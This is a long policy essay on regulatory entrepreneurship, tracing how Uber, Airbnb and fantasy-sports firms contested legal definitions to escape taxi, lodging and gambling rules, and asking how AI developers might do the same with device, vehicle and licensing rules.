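# How AI developers may use regulatory entrepreneurship to escape sector-specific safety rules

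## Regulatory entrepreneurship and the legal definitions it works on

Regulatory entrepreneurship is the practice of building a business whose success depends on a change in the law. The best-known cases are Uber and Airbnb, which opened in cities whose taxi or lodging rules, read literally, prohibited much of what they did, and then worked to change those rules. AI developers now sell self-driving cars, software that interprets medical data, and chatbots that answer questions about illness, contracts or investments. Governments regulated these fields long before AI developers entered them, and each has its own safety rules, such as device approval, vehicle permits or professional licensing. A developer can comply with such a rule, try to change it, or argue that it does not cover the product.

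The term comes from the American law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, whose article *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) applies it to firms for which "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan". The definition applies to a line of business, not a whole company. An earlier draft (Barry and Pollman, 2016) gives Google as the example. Google's search engine was legal and profitable, but the company went into self-driving cars knowing that states would have to open their roads to them. A large AI developer can therefore be a regulatory entrepreneur in one product and an ordinary firm in the rest.

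A firm can also get what it needs without a change in the written law, if a regulator credibly commits to not enforcing a rule. Whether a company counts as a regulatory entrepreneur is also a matter of degree, as the two professors admit. They call Federal Express a borderline case because it won deregulation of air cargo in 1977 but had first planned to work within the old rules, and tried to change them only when that failed.

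### Three tactics, and where they work

Regulatory entrepreneurship is best known for the tactic of selling a product before anyone has settled whether the sale is legal. Law often lags behind technology, so a firm can say that legislators never had its product in mind, even where their wording plainly covers it. Barry and Pollman think that whether this reading is correct is "not a first-order concern" for the firm at launch. The investor Marc Andreessen once relayed a lawyer's advice that regulators could treat bitcoin as a currency, a commodity or a security, that they would fight over which of them had charge of it, and that the investors' job was "to sneak through the fight".

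The next step is to grow fast enough to become "too big to ban". Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, used Airbnb to explain the timing. Established businesses have to notice the newcomer, and officials then have to debate, draft, pass and enforce a rule. By that time the company has customers all over the world. On this view, growth has political as well as commercial value, which is why some firms have sold below cost to get it.

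The customers then become a political force. Uber, for example, many times used its app to send users petitions and officials' addresses. Regulatory entrepreneurs make the issue as public as they can, whereas conventional lobbying relies on quiet access to officials. They still hire lobbyists, however, and put political operatives on their boards.

Regulatory entrepreneurship suits some businesses better than others. The firm must be able to add users quickly and cheaply, hear from them often, and appeal to a broad public. Affluent users help because, according to research on American policy, laws change most readily when high earners want the change. Lower-income users help too, because their stories make better advertisements. Startups have an advantage over older companies, partly because their investors will pay for growth long before the company makes a profit.

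The kind of law matters at least as much. A firm can treat a civil fine as a cost of business, but not a prison sentence for its executives. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and mobile-payment companies have been more careful as a result. State and local rules are easier to change than national ones, because campaigns cost less and a firm can choose where to run them. Legislatures and mayors are also easier to sway than judges. The file-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming service Aereo both challenged federal copyright law, lost in federal court and went bankrupt. Defeat in federal court is likely but not certain, since the makers of video recorders won their copyright case in the Supreme Court.

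A chatbot meets the business conditions about as well as any product could, but how well it meets the legal conditions depends on the sector. American states decide who may practise law and, for the most part, which vehicles may operate on their roads, while the federal government approves medical devices. If the theory is right, the strategy should work better against bar rules and road permits than against device law.

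### Lobbying, arbitrage and avoision

Ordinary lobbying protects or enlarges a business that is already legal. American carmakers, for example, have long fought fuel-economy and emissions standards that raise their costs. Tesla, by contrast, needed new law to carry out its business plan, because its founders decided from the beginning to sell directly to customers, which many states prohibited.

In regulatory arbitrage, a firm arranges itself or its product to fall under a lighter rule that already exists, without changing the law. According to the essay *Innovators Succeed Outside of Regulators' Boxes*, Uber in its early days avoided hostile local taxi commissions by registering with California's utility commission as a "pre-arranged" black-car service, and its app made the pre-arrangement almost instant. But Pollman, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), points out that where the rules generally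 prohibit a new business model, changing them may be more promising than choosing among them.

Avoision, conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The word comes from arguments about tax, and Private Client Tax's *Tax Avoidance* traces it to a 1979 book in which economists saw no economic difference between avoidance and evasion. Lyft, Uber's rival, for example, called its passengers' payments "donations". The same essay that describes Uber's black-car registration calls this a "transparent ruse" and adds that it gave the company time to build public support. So a firm can begin with avoision and move on to regulatory entrepreneurship. Omari Simmons, who reviewed Pollman and Barry's article for Jotwell in 2018, warned that the line between regulatory entrepreneurship and arbitrage may also blur in practice.

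Wu (2017), in *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, recalls that internet businesses of the late 1990s and early 2000s relied on concealment or geography to avoid the law. The next generation operated openly and used what Wu calls mimicry, shaping regulated conduct to look like unregulated conduct. Mimicry requires a firm to know exactly which features of its conduct trigger the rule.

### The facts that trigger a rule

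A sector rule applies only when a particular fact, its classification trigger, is present. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, explain why triggers become outdated. Lawmakers usually decide who needs a permit and whom to inspect by looking at how the industry works at the time, so when the form of a business changes, the trigger may no longer coincide with the danger. Hotel fire rules, for example, presume an owner with full-time staff who can meet the inspector. Someone who lets a spare bedroom for ten days a year has no such staff, but the guest still needs a way out of a burning building.

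Four kinds of trigger matter most for AI products.

**Declared purpose.** Whether medical-device law applies to a product depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose for which its maker offers it, as judged by the regulator. A wrist sensor can count as a medical device if it is sold for detecting heart disease but not if it is sold for tracking exercise. A firm can contest the classification by promising "wellness" instead of diagnosis, or by adding a disclaimer. The regulator can respond with evidence of how the firm actually promotes the product. This is harder with a general-purpose AI model, which is offered for many tasks and has no single declared use. Its maker may truthfully say that it never sold a medical product, even though many people use the model as one.

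**Activity performed.** Other rules cover anyone who carries passengers for hire, takes bets, lets rooms or gives legal advice. A firm may respond to these rules by redescribing what it does, saying that it brokers rides rather than runs taxis, or that it supplies legal information rather than advice. In 2015, Tennessee's attorney general considered a similar question, whether homes let through websites such as Airbnb were "hotels" for the purposes of an occupancy tax. The opinion, which Biber and colleagues quote, concluded that they were, but it treated the hosts as the hotels' operators because the websites neither owned nor controlled the rooms. The tax therefore applied, but the hosts, not the companies, had to collect it.

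**Who makes the final decision.** Under a human-review exemption, a rule applies only where software acts alone, or applies less strictly where a person checks the output first. A firm can try to qualify by putting a person at the end of the process, such as a doctor who confirms a finding or a loan officer who approves a loan. If the loan officer has ten seconds for each case and accepts every recommendation, the applicant gains nothing from the review, but a rule that merely requires human review would still count the loan as a human decision. The exemption's effect therefore depends largely on whether the rule requires a real check or only a person's involvement.

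**Status.** Some duties apply only to parties with a particular legal status, such as employers, licence holders or manufacturers. Employment law protects employees, for example, and Uber claims that its drivers are independent contractors. To avoid a duty of this kind, a firm can rewrite its contracts or arrange for a licensed partner to take the duty on. It can also argue that a licensing rule covers only persons and that software is not a person, but this leaves open whether the company behind the software is practising without a licence.

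A firm that avoids one trigger may still meet others, and some mismatches between a business and the law are not disputes about triggers. Biber and colleagues call it an End-run when a firm argues that a rule does not reach it. In an Exemption, the firm clearly fits an exception that lawmakers wrote for something smaller. American fair-housing law, for instance, exempts some owners who rent out rooms in their own homes, and Airbnb vastly increased the number of such rentals. A Gap is a new problem that no rule covers. A Solution is a product that the rule covers but that handles the rule's underlying problem better than established firms do. Companies also dispute which label applies. Uber will present itself as a Solution, while taxi companies will call it an End-run. Developers of self-driving cars can likewise claim to offer a Solution whenever they argue that their cars crash less than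 human drivers.

### When early entry pays

The reasons for launching first and arguing later can be put in a simple model. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a finding from the literature. Let G be the monthly profit from selling without approval, d the number of months approval takes, C the cost of compliance, q the chance that the regulator enforces the rule, and F the firm's total loss if that happens. The firm enters before approval when

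G × d + C > q × F

The left side is the firm's gain from not waiting, which is the profit it earns during the waiting period plus the compliance costs it avoids. The right side is its expected loss. If G = $2 million, d = 18, C = $10 million and F = $100 million, the gain is $36 million + $10 million = $46 million, and entry pays whenever q is below 46%.

Slow approval makes early entry more tempting. The threshold rises to 58% if approval takes 24 months and drops to 22% if it takes six. Small penalties have a stronger effect. If F were $40 million, entry would pay even if enforcement were certain. Barry and Pollman make this point about firms that can simply pay their fines.

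Now suppose that q, the chance of enforcement, is 60% for a firm with no users and falls by four percentage points for every 100,000 users it gains.

| Users when the regulator decides | q | Expected loss | Net gain from early entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | $60m | −$14m |
| 350,000 | 46% | $46m | $0 |
| 500,000 | 40% | $40m | $6m |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | $20m | $26m |

A regulator needs time to act, so the firm should judge the gamble by q on the day the regulator decides, not at launch, when the gamble looks bad. A firm that expects to have a million users by then should enter, and could spend up to $26 million on cut-price service to attract them and still expect to at least break even. Selling at a loss can therefore make sense even if the customers never become profitable.

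The model holds F fixed, though a bigger firm may have more to lose. It assumes that approval will eventually come and that early entry avoids compliance costs, when it may only postpone them. It also omits prison and private lawsuits. Popularity gives little protection against lawsuits, because a competitor or injured customer with a right to sue has no reason to care how many people like the product. The largest omission is harm to people outside the firm, which counts only to the extent that it raises q or F. A launch can therefore be profitable for the company and still leave everyone else worse off.

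### Whether the public gains

Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, makes a democratic case for the strategy in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (Kang, 2024). He notes that many old rules protect established firms and that few voters know about these rules. A company that opens without permission lets people try the service and forces officials to decide in public view. If it waited for permission, regulators might refuse before anyone knew what was at stake. Kang compares the result to a referendum, which companies can lose. The scooter-rental firms Bird and Lime copied Uber's method and reached 125 cities within about a year. But their scooters cluttered the pavements, they had no large body of drivers to speak up for them, and they were not replacing a service that people already disliked, so cities restricted them without much backlash.

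Kang's own evidence also shows a weakness in the comparison. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, voted 56% to 44% against the terms that Uber and Lyft wanted. The companies left the city and later got the treatment they preferred from the state legislature, which overrode Austin's rules. Kang puts this in a footnote, but it deserves more room because a referendum has little force if the losing side can get a higher government to override the result.

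Critics object that the public bears the risk during the experiment. Ride-hailing firms at first claimed that taxi insurance minimums and fingerprint checks did not apply to them. Edelman and Geradin wrote in *Spontaneous Deregulation* (2016) that many successful platforms ignore laws that appear to prohibit their approach, though Edelman also advised companies that compete with major platforms. The Mercatus Center replied that rules protecting established firms had created the opening for platforms. Simmons, in the Jotwell review, worried that users whom a company rallies may be its instruments more than its supporters. Pollman has since called, in The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023), for more systematic study of how startups affect employees and customers.

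Much of this disagreement depends on the rule. A cap on the number of taxis raises fares and waiting times, and passengers can judge a service without the cap by using it. A safety rule guards against rare harm, and customers learn almost nothing about that risk from good experiences. They can't tell from a hundred pleasant rides whether the insurer would pay after a crash, or from a hundred plausible chatbot answers how it handles an unusual symptom. Kang notes that Uber and Lyft generally gave way on rider safety while they fought limits on entry and competition. The democratic argument is therefore weaker for device approval than for taxi permits. Licensing of lawyers is a mixed case because it protects both clients and lawyers' incomes.

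Biber and colleagues propose a procedure for regulators that starts from neutrality, meaning that the law should neither penalise nor subsidise a firm for the way it organises its business. Banning a newcomer outright or exempting it from the rules would breach neutrality, so a regulator should normally apply the existing rules to everyone or write new ones. Safety can justify an exception. Federal hazardous waste law, for example, demands financial guarantees that keep small firms out, and Biber and colleagues accept this because a firm that goes bankrupt after a spill cannot clean it up. Only after considering neutrality and safety should the regulator ask whether established firms that relied on the old rules deserve compensation, and paying them directly is better than compensating them with a rule that keeps newcomers out. The procedure makes a regulator look past what a firm calls itself,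 but it does not settle the sort of question that is central to the AI disputes, such as whether a chatbot's answer about chest pain raises the same concerns as a doctor's.

Wu would tolerate some avoidance of the law because someone has to prompt a second look at old rules. In the meantime, Wu wants officials to enforce those rules vigorously unless they are obviously obsolete. Enforcement produces a contest in which the public can decide whether a rule's purpose still matters. Kang quotes this passage in support. But a firm that grows too big to ban before any case begins avoids the contest that, for Wu, makes its conduct tolerable.

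## Ride-hailing, home-sharing and fantasy-sports firms, 2009 to 2017

Uber, Airbnb and the fantasy-sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel each built a business around a disputed definition. Uber said it was a technology company, not a carrier. Airbnb said it was a listing site, not a lodging business, and the fantasy-sports companies said they ran games of skill, not gambling. California's regulator answered Uber's argument point by point, which was the fullest official response any of these arguments received.

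### Uber and the definition of a carrier

Uber opened to the public in San Francisco in July 2010 as UberCab, an app for booking a luxury car with a licensed driver. Within three months the city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and other charter cars, ordered it to stop running a taxi company without a licence. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. According to *Design Thinking* (2017), a law-review article on platform regulation, Uber's lawyers argued that it only referred customers to drivers, as the travel site Expedia refers them to airlines. By the end of the year the regulators had agreed that Uber did not have to register. *Innovators Succeed Outside of Regulators' Boxes* says instead that Uber registered as a black-car service. In 2013, however, the commission was still considering whether to make Uber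 get a permit, so the first account looks more likely.

In 2012, Lyft, SideCar and Tickengo went further and let ordinary people sell rides in their own cars. The commission ordered them to stop, but they kept going, and it issued $20,000 citations to Lyft, SideCar and Uber. Although Uber had itself objected to licensing rules, it first responded to its new rivals by lobbying the commission to shut them down. In early 2013, the commission let the companies operate under temporary agreements while it wrote permanent rules. Uber signed an agreement too and entered the business.

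When the CPUC began work on the rules, it described the effects of these businesses on public safety as unknown. It also had to decide whether it had any authority to regulate them. Under California law, anyone who transports people by motor vehicle for compensation on public roads is a "charter-party carrier", with some exceptions. Uber replied that it did not transport anyone. It also cited a state law that barred the commission from regulating internet-based services, and federal law on information services. It added that Google had not become an electric utility by offering PowerMeter, an app that showed households how much electricity they used.

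The CPUC rejected all of this in September in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013). It reasoned that it was regulating the ride, not the app, and that a new way of ordering a ride did not change what the passenger was buying. In its view, Uber did essentially the same job as a limousine company's dispatch office. Unlike PowerMeter, which took no money from anyone, Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed on the rest. The commission conceded that the PowerMeter comparison might have worked if Uber had only shown people a map of available cars.

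Lyft and SideCar argued instead that their passengers' payments were voluntary. In response, the commission cited a 1965 case about a skating rink owner who wanted to drive customers to the rink. Even free rides would have counted as transport for compensation, because they brought the rink business.

The companies did win on the definition of prearrangement. Charter carriers can take only prearranged rides, whereas taxis can pick people up on the street and are regulated by cities. A taxi trade association argued that a car available on demand is not prearranged. Washington State required at least 15 minutes' notice, and an international association of transport regulators had proposed 30. The commission set no minimum and held that downloading the app and entering a location counted as prearrangement. This probably mattered more to the companies than losing the argument about carriers.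 A 30-minute wait would have spoiled the service, and the alternative to charter rules was city taxi law, which often limits the number of cabs.

The commission then created a new category, the "transportation network company", for firms that use an app to connect passengers with drivers in their own cars. Each company had to get a permit, carry $1 million of insurance per incident, check drivers' criminal records, train them and put their cars through a 19-point inspection. It could not own the cars, and its drivers could not accept street hails. The commission did not cap the number of cars or set fares. Its president, Michael Peevey, said in a CPUC (2013) press release that the rules allowed the new companies to compete with older forms of transport. Uber, which had earlier denied the commission's authority, had already welcomed the draft. In *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward*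 (2013), it told customers that its core business with professional drivers could "continue without change".

The insurance rule addressed a risk to people outside the company. The commission imagined a limousine driver who took a booking through Uber, calculated the fare by Uber's method and then had a crash. The limousine's insurer might refuse to pay, arguing that the car was no longer operating as a limousine. Uber would presumably say that it was only an app and that the driver already had insurance. The injured person might then receive nothing. So the commission gave Uber 30 days to prove that it had $1 million of cover for its black-car rides as well, even though it postponed the question of a permit for that service.

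Uber accepted the category but did not obey all of its rules. In January 2016 the CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) held that Uber's Californian subsidiary had failed to comply with the 2013 decision and should have its licence suspended.

### Riders, legislatures and Austin

California's rules became a template for other states and cities. By March 2015, according to a press report that Barry and Pollman quote, governments in about 30 North American markets had created new licensing and safety rules for ride-hailing companies or were approving them. Uber had usually started service before the new rules existed. It also cut prices to grow faster. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, it at one point lowered fares by 25% and paid drivers the difference.

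In Virginia, the pressure worked quickly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, and Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds wrote, and the official spent the weekend answering. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transport secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and several weeks later Virginia granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

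In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of Uber's fleet. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed every user a predicted wait of 25 minutes, then a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. The button was effective advertising, but its fixed forecast was poor evidence about the policy.

Austin, Texas, insisted on fingerprinting drivers, whereas California let each company run its own criminal checks. In May 2016 Uber and Lyft asked Austin's voters to approve a lighter rule, lost the vote, which Kang describes, and stopped service. *Design Thinking* points out that Uber could afford to do without the revenue from one city. Smaller services that accepted fingerprinting, including the non-profit RideAustin, replaced some of the lost service, so the rule did not make ride-hailing impossible. In 2017 the Texas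 legislature took the power to regulate ride-hailing companies away from cities and required state permits and background checks but not fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin.

By then, Uber's old claim to be outside transport law hardly mattered, because the companies accepted that some government would regulate their rides and were fighting over which one. Pre-emption, in which a higher level of government displaces local rules, let them win a safety dispute that they had lost among the people most affected by it. The Texas law may still have been the better policy, since one set of rules for a whole state is cheaper to follow and it's hard to say how many crimes fingerprinting would have prevented. Neither the 2016 vote nor the companies' departure settled which policy was better.

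### Greyball

Uber also built a program called Greyball to evade inspectors. It recognised when an enforcement officer was using the app to request a car, and cancelled the ride. This made it hard for officers in Portland, Oregon, to gather evidence that Uber was operating illegally. Uber allegedly used Greyball in other parts of the world too, and the US Department of Justice began investigating whether its use amounted to obstruction of justice. In a 2013 white paper, Uber had claimed to operate only where it had at least tacit approval from regulators.

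Greyball is hard to reconcile with the case for launching first. Kang's defence depends on officials having to decide in public view, and Wu's depends on enforcement that tests whether an old rule still has a purpose. Inspectors cannot easily start that test if they cannot get a ride. A company confident in its reading of taxi law might have welcomed a citation as a chance to argue its case before a judge. Uber had argued openly in California that the rules did not apply to it, but in Portland it hid the facts that officials would need to disagree.

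### Airbnb and the booking fee

Airbnb operated in San Francisco for six years while a law from the 1980s banned all short-term rentals. In 2014 the city legalised them, limited the number of days a home could be rented and required hosts to register, but it struggled to enforce either condition. Opponents then put Proposition F on the November 2015 ballot. It would have tightened the limit, made Airbnb and its hosts report data every quarter, and let neighbours sue. Airbnb spent $8 million against the measure and sent hosts and guests door to door to campaign, and voters rejected it.

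The victory was short-lived, because in June 2016 the city's supervisors made Airbnb itself responsible for unregistered listings, with fines of up to $1,000 a day and criminal penalties. Airbnb sued under the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Its description of itself as a listing site was now a legal defence. The defence could be a strong one, since a law that punished Airbnb for showing a listing would have treated it as a publisher.

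The city amended the law to remove the restrictions on publishing a listing and instead make it an offence to collect a fee for booking an unregistered home. In November 2016 a federal judge found that Airbnb was unlikely to win, because the new wording penalised taking the fee rather than publishing the advertisement. Within a week Airbnb's head of policy was offering to share information about hosts through a simpler registration system. California's commission had relied on much the same fact about Uber. Both companies took part in the sale, even though they could plausibly say that someone else owned the car or the room.

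New York started with a stricter rule. A 2010 state law prohibited people from renting out a home for less than 30 days unless a permanent resident was there too. Airbnb offered to help write a law that would put an occupancy tax on its hosts, which would have made it harder for the state to keep calling their rentals illegal. The attorney general instead demanded hosts' names and addresses. A judge found the demand too broad, and Airbnb eventually gave anonymised data in response to a narrower one. In 2016 New York banned advertisements for the prohibited rentals, with fines of up to $7,500. Airbnb sued within hours and settled by early December.

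### Fantasy sports and the definition of gambling

DraftKings and FanDuel charged people to enter contests in which they picked imaginary teams of real athletes and won or lost based on how those athletes performed. The companies kept a share of the entry fees and paid out the rest as prizes. They defended the product rather than their role in selling it, arguing that the contests were games of skill because choosing a good team takes knowledge. But New York's penal law defines a contest of chance as one whose outcome depends to a material degree on chance, even if skill also plays a part. For example, a player can study every statistic and still lose because an athlete gets injured in the first minute.

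FanDuel and DraftKings put growth ahead of profit, returning much of their revenue as prizes and spending millions on advertising during sports broadcasts. When New York's attorney general concluded in November 2015 that they were breaking the law, both responded by citing how many customers they had. FanDuel complained that a politician was telling "hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers" they could not play a game they loved, and DraftKings promised to fight for its "over half a million customers" in the state. DraftKings also said it disagreed with the attorney general's reasoning. The number of customers has no bearing on whether a contest depends on chance, but it matters a good deal to a legislature. In August 2016 New York passed a law declaring that such contests were not games of chance.

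### Ride-hailing and road deaths

Economists have since tried to measure one of the safety effects that California's regulators called unknown, and their results conflict. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) associated the arrival of ride-hailing with about 3% more fatal accidents and deaths, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. The study covered 2,970 American towns and cities from 2001 to 2016, of which 1,199 got ride-hailing before 2017, and used launch dates from Uber and Lyft. It compared the change in places where a service arrived with the change over the same period in places where it had not (a difference-in-differences design), after allowing for each city's existing trend, income and population.

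Their explanation has two parts:

change in accidents = (effect of miles driven × change in miles) + (effect of driver quality × change in quality)

Ride-hailing can make the average driver safer by keeping drunk people from driving, but it also adds miles. Figures from New York City suggest that for every 5.1 miles with a passenger, a driver covers another 3.5 while waiting for a fare or going to pick up a passenger. In one survey of seven metropolitan areas, only 39% of respondents would otherwise have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi. The rest would have walked, cycled, used public transport or stayed at home. On these numbers, the extra driving could easily outweigh the benefit of fewer drunk drivers.

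Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, reached the opposite result with better data on use. Uber gave them monthly trip counts from July 2012 to the start of 2017 for census areas of about 4,000 people each, and they compared changes in fatal crashes with changes in the number of nearby rides. They estimated that ride-hailing reduced alcohol-related deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%, mostly at night and on weekends, when drunk driving is most common. *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports a revised estimate of 5.4% fewer deaths in the areas where Uber operates. Those areas had about 15,900 road deaths a year, so the revised estimate implies very roughly 860 lives saved annually. A 3% increase on the same base would mean about 480 more deaths.

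The findings conflict partly because the studies measure exposure differently. Using launch dates treats a city with a handful of rides the same as a city with thousands. Anderson and Davis found that launch dates explained less than 3% of the local variation in use. When they repeated their analysis with launch dates, they got a mixture of increases and decreases, none statistically significant. But the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Barrios and colleagues also tried a measure of intensity, based on Google searches for the companies' names, and still found an increase.

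Barrios and colleagues report that without an adjustment for each city's own trend, they too would have found fewer alcohol-related accidents. They add that the federal crash database's classification of such accidents changed in 2008, which could distort comparisons with earlier years. Their comparison group also includes places that never got ride-hailing, whereas Anderson and Davis kept only areas that had some rides by the end of the period, because areas without rides tend to be less urban.

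The evidence for a reduction is somewhat stronger, because actual trips measure use better than search terms or launch dates do, and the timing of the effect fits the explanation. It is not conclusive, because rides may have grown fastest in districts where roads were becoming safer for other reasons, and Uber's staff had the final say on which data to release. Uber and Lyft declined to give Barrios and colleagues any data on drivers and usage. California required the companies to report trips and accidents, but the CPUC initially let them do so confidentially.

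Neither study tests the rules that the companies fought over. If ride-hailing keeps drunk people from driving, it should do so whether or not the company waited for a permit or fingerprinted its drivers. Counts of road deaths also leave out passengers assaulted by drivers and injured people who went without compensation.

### Which taxi rules were worth keeping

The companies' best defence was that taxi rules served taxi owners. Many cities issued few licences and fixed fares by formula, so passengers had trouble finding a cab when demand was high. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told members of Congress in 2013 that the taxi industry had captured its regulators. Many economists agreed with at least part of this. In 2014 the University of Chicago asked a panel of 43 whether consumers would gain if Uber and Lyft competed with taxis without restrictions on prices or routes, and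 everyone who answered said yes. But the question assumed that all the companies would face the same "genuine safety and insurance requirements", which was a large part of the dispute between regulators and the companies.

Edelman and Geradin make a similar distinction. They would drop rules that mainly protect established firms from competition, and keep those that protect customers and third parties, such as pedestrians or neighbours, who have no say in the transaction. Limits on the number of cabs belong mostly in the first group, and insurance and vehicle inspection requirements in the second. California's 2013 rules follow this division closely. Even a rule worth keeping may fit only the older kind of business, the mismatch that Biber and colleagues describe. An inspection system designed for a taxi company's own fleet doesn't suit thousands of privately owned cars, but those cars still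 need safety checks. California solved this by making the ride-hailing company responsible for inspecting each driver's car.

Fingerprinting is harder to classify. It is meant to protect passengers, who cannot investigate a driver from the pavement, but it also slows the recruitment of part-time drivers, which burdens a ride-hailing company more than a taxi firm with a stable workforce. Uber and Lyft could therefore call Austin's rule a barrier to entry, the city could call it basic protection for passengers, and both would be partly right.

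## How courts, voters and legislatures classified the platform firms, 2017 to 2026

Uber kept claiming to be a technology company and not a carrier for most of a decade after California's regulators rejected the claim. It used the claim to contest taxi licensing in Europe, and to contest the duties an employer owes its drivers in California and Britain. Judges in these places mostly rejected it too. But the platform companies kept much of what they wanted by redesigning their services, rewriting their contracts or, in California, asking the voters to change the law.

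### Who controls the ride or the room

Uber's claim that it sold information rather than transport mattered under EU law, which protects "information society services". These are roughly paid services that a company supplies online at a customer's request. A member state can restrict such a service from another member state only on limited grounds, and must notify the European Commission first. These rules would make it hard for Barcelona to demand taxi licences from Uber if it sold information. Transport has no such protection, so Spain could set its own conditions if that was what Uber sold.

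A Barcelona taxi drivers' association, Élite Taxi, sued Uber in 2014 over its use of unlicensed drivers in their own cars. According to the labour-law scholar Durri, Uber argued that its app was only a technical platform. The Spanish judge referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the CJEU accepted that merely connecting a driver with a passenger could count as an information service, but found that Uber did more than that.

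The judges reasoned that without the app, these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have found them. They also pointed to Uber's control over the service. The company set at least the maximum fare, collected it before paying the driver a share, and could exclude drivers whose cars or conduct fell short. Agence Europe's *Uber provides transport services that can be regulated by the Member States* summarises the court's finding that Uber had created an urban transport system and organised its general operation. The app was therefore part of a larger service whose main component was the ride.

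Two years later Airbnb won a similar case. A French tourism association had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the licence French law required. According to the CJEU's press release, *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent’s professional licence* (2019), connecting hosts with guests was an information society service even though Airbnb also sold them some extras. People had let rooms through agents and classified advertisements long before Airbnb. Airbnb did not choose the homes or set the rents, though it offered hosts an optional tool for estimating a price.

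Airbnb also benefited from France's failure to notify the Commission and Ireland, where Airbnb was based, of its licensing law. This made the law unenforceable against the company, as the law firm Elvinger Hoss explains in *E-Commerce Directive*. The judges did not decide whether France could have justified the licence if it had notified them.

The CJEU distinguished the two cases by whether the platform had decisive influence over the terms of the underlying service. Collecting payment is not enough, because Airbnb did that too. In San Francisco, by contrast, the city could hold Airbnb responsible for unregistered homes because of its booking fee. In 2020 the CJEU applied the same test to Star Taxi App, a Romanian service that passed requests to licensed taxi drivers without setting or collecting the fare, and held that it was an information service.

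Delano's *Uber transport service can be regulated* called the 2017 judgment a blow to Uber's plans for expansion, because Uber could not extend its service with unlicensed drivers across Europe. Uber had already stopped that service in Spain after a Madrid judge banned it in 2014, and had returned with licensed hire-car drivers. The control test settled who could regulate Uber, but left the quality of the regulation to local politics. Catalonia, for example, then used its power over transport to require 15 minutes' notice for every hire-car booking. Uber left Barcelona in early 2019 and returned two years later working with taxis. The notice period protected taxi drivers but probably did not make anyone safer. In 2023 the CJEU struck down another Barcelona restriction, a cap on hire-car licences, partly because protecting the taxi trade's income did not justify it.

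Airbnb's victory was also limited. In 2020 the CJEU let French cities require hosts to get permission for short lets, and in 2021 a Paris court fined Airbnb about €8 million for listing homes without registration numbers. Since May 2026, EU rules have required rental platforms to share booking data with the authorities. Host registration and platform data thus gave governments much of what France could not get by licensing Airbnb.

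### California's ABC test

By this time the more expensive dispute was over whether the companies were legally employers. American employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries at work, which independent contractors generally are not. California's courts had long distinguished employees from contractors by weighing about a dozen factors, none with a fixed weight, so a company could adjust its practices on a few and argue about the rest.

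The California Supreme Court replaced this approach for wage rules in April 2018. The case concerned Dynamex, a courier company that had converted its employee drivers to contractors in 2004 to save money. Under what lawyers call the ABC test, the court presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
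- **B.** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C.** The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

The company bears the burden of proof and loses if it fails on any one point. Point B is the hardest to satisfy through contract terms. In the court's example, a plumber hired to repair a leak in a shop meets it because the shop does not sell plumbing. A seamstress who sews dresses at home for a dressmaker does not, even if she chooses her own hours.

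In 2019 California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), which extended the test to most of the state's employment law from January 2020. Uber's chief lawyer, Tony West, responded that driving was outside the usual course of Uber's business, because Uber ran a technology platform for digital marketplaces. Uber also changed its app so that Californian drivers could see the destination before accepting a trip, refuse requests without penalty and, in some places, set their own prices as a multiple of Uber's. These changes gave drivers some freedom and helped with point A, but not with point B.

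California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020. In August a judge ordered both companies to stop classifying drivers as contractors, and they threatened to shut down in the state within days. An appeals court suspended the order, then upheld it in October. Less than two weeks later, voters passed Proposition 22, which allowed the companies to classify drivers as contractors.

As a result, AB 5 mainly affected people other than app drivers. Economists at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation, estimated in 2024 that self-employment fell by about 10.5% in the occupations AB 5 covered and that total employment in them fell by 4.4%. They found no robust offsetting increase in ordinary jobs. If that is right, some freelancers lost work and few gained the protections of employment. But the law took effect ten weeks before the pandemic closed much of California,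 and it is hard to separate the effects of the two, even by comparing California with other states. The legislature seems to have accepted part of the complaint, since it added exemptions for musicians, writers, translators and many others in September 2020.

### Proposition 22

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates wrote their own exemption and put it to California voters as Proposition 22. They spent about $200 million on the campaign, then a state record for a ballot measure, against roughly $20 million by opponents. Uber also campaigned in its app, warning drivers of lost jobs and riders of longer waits. The measure passed in November 2020 with about 59% of the vote, and the companies had spent around $20 for each vote in favour.

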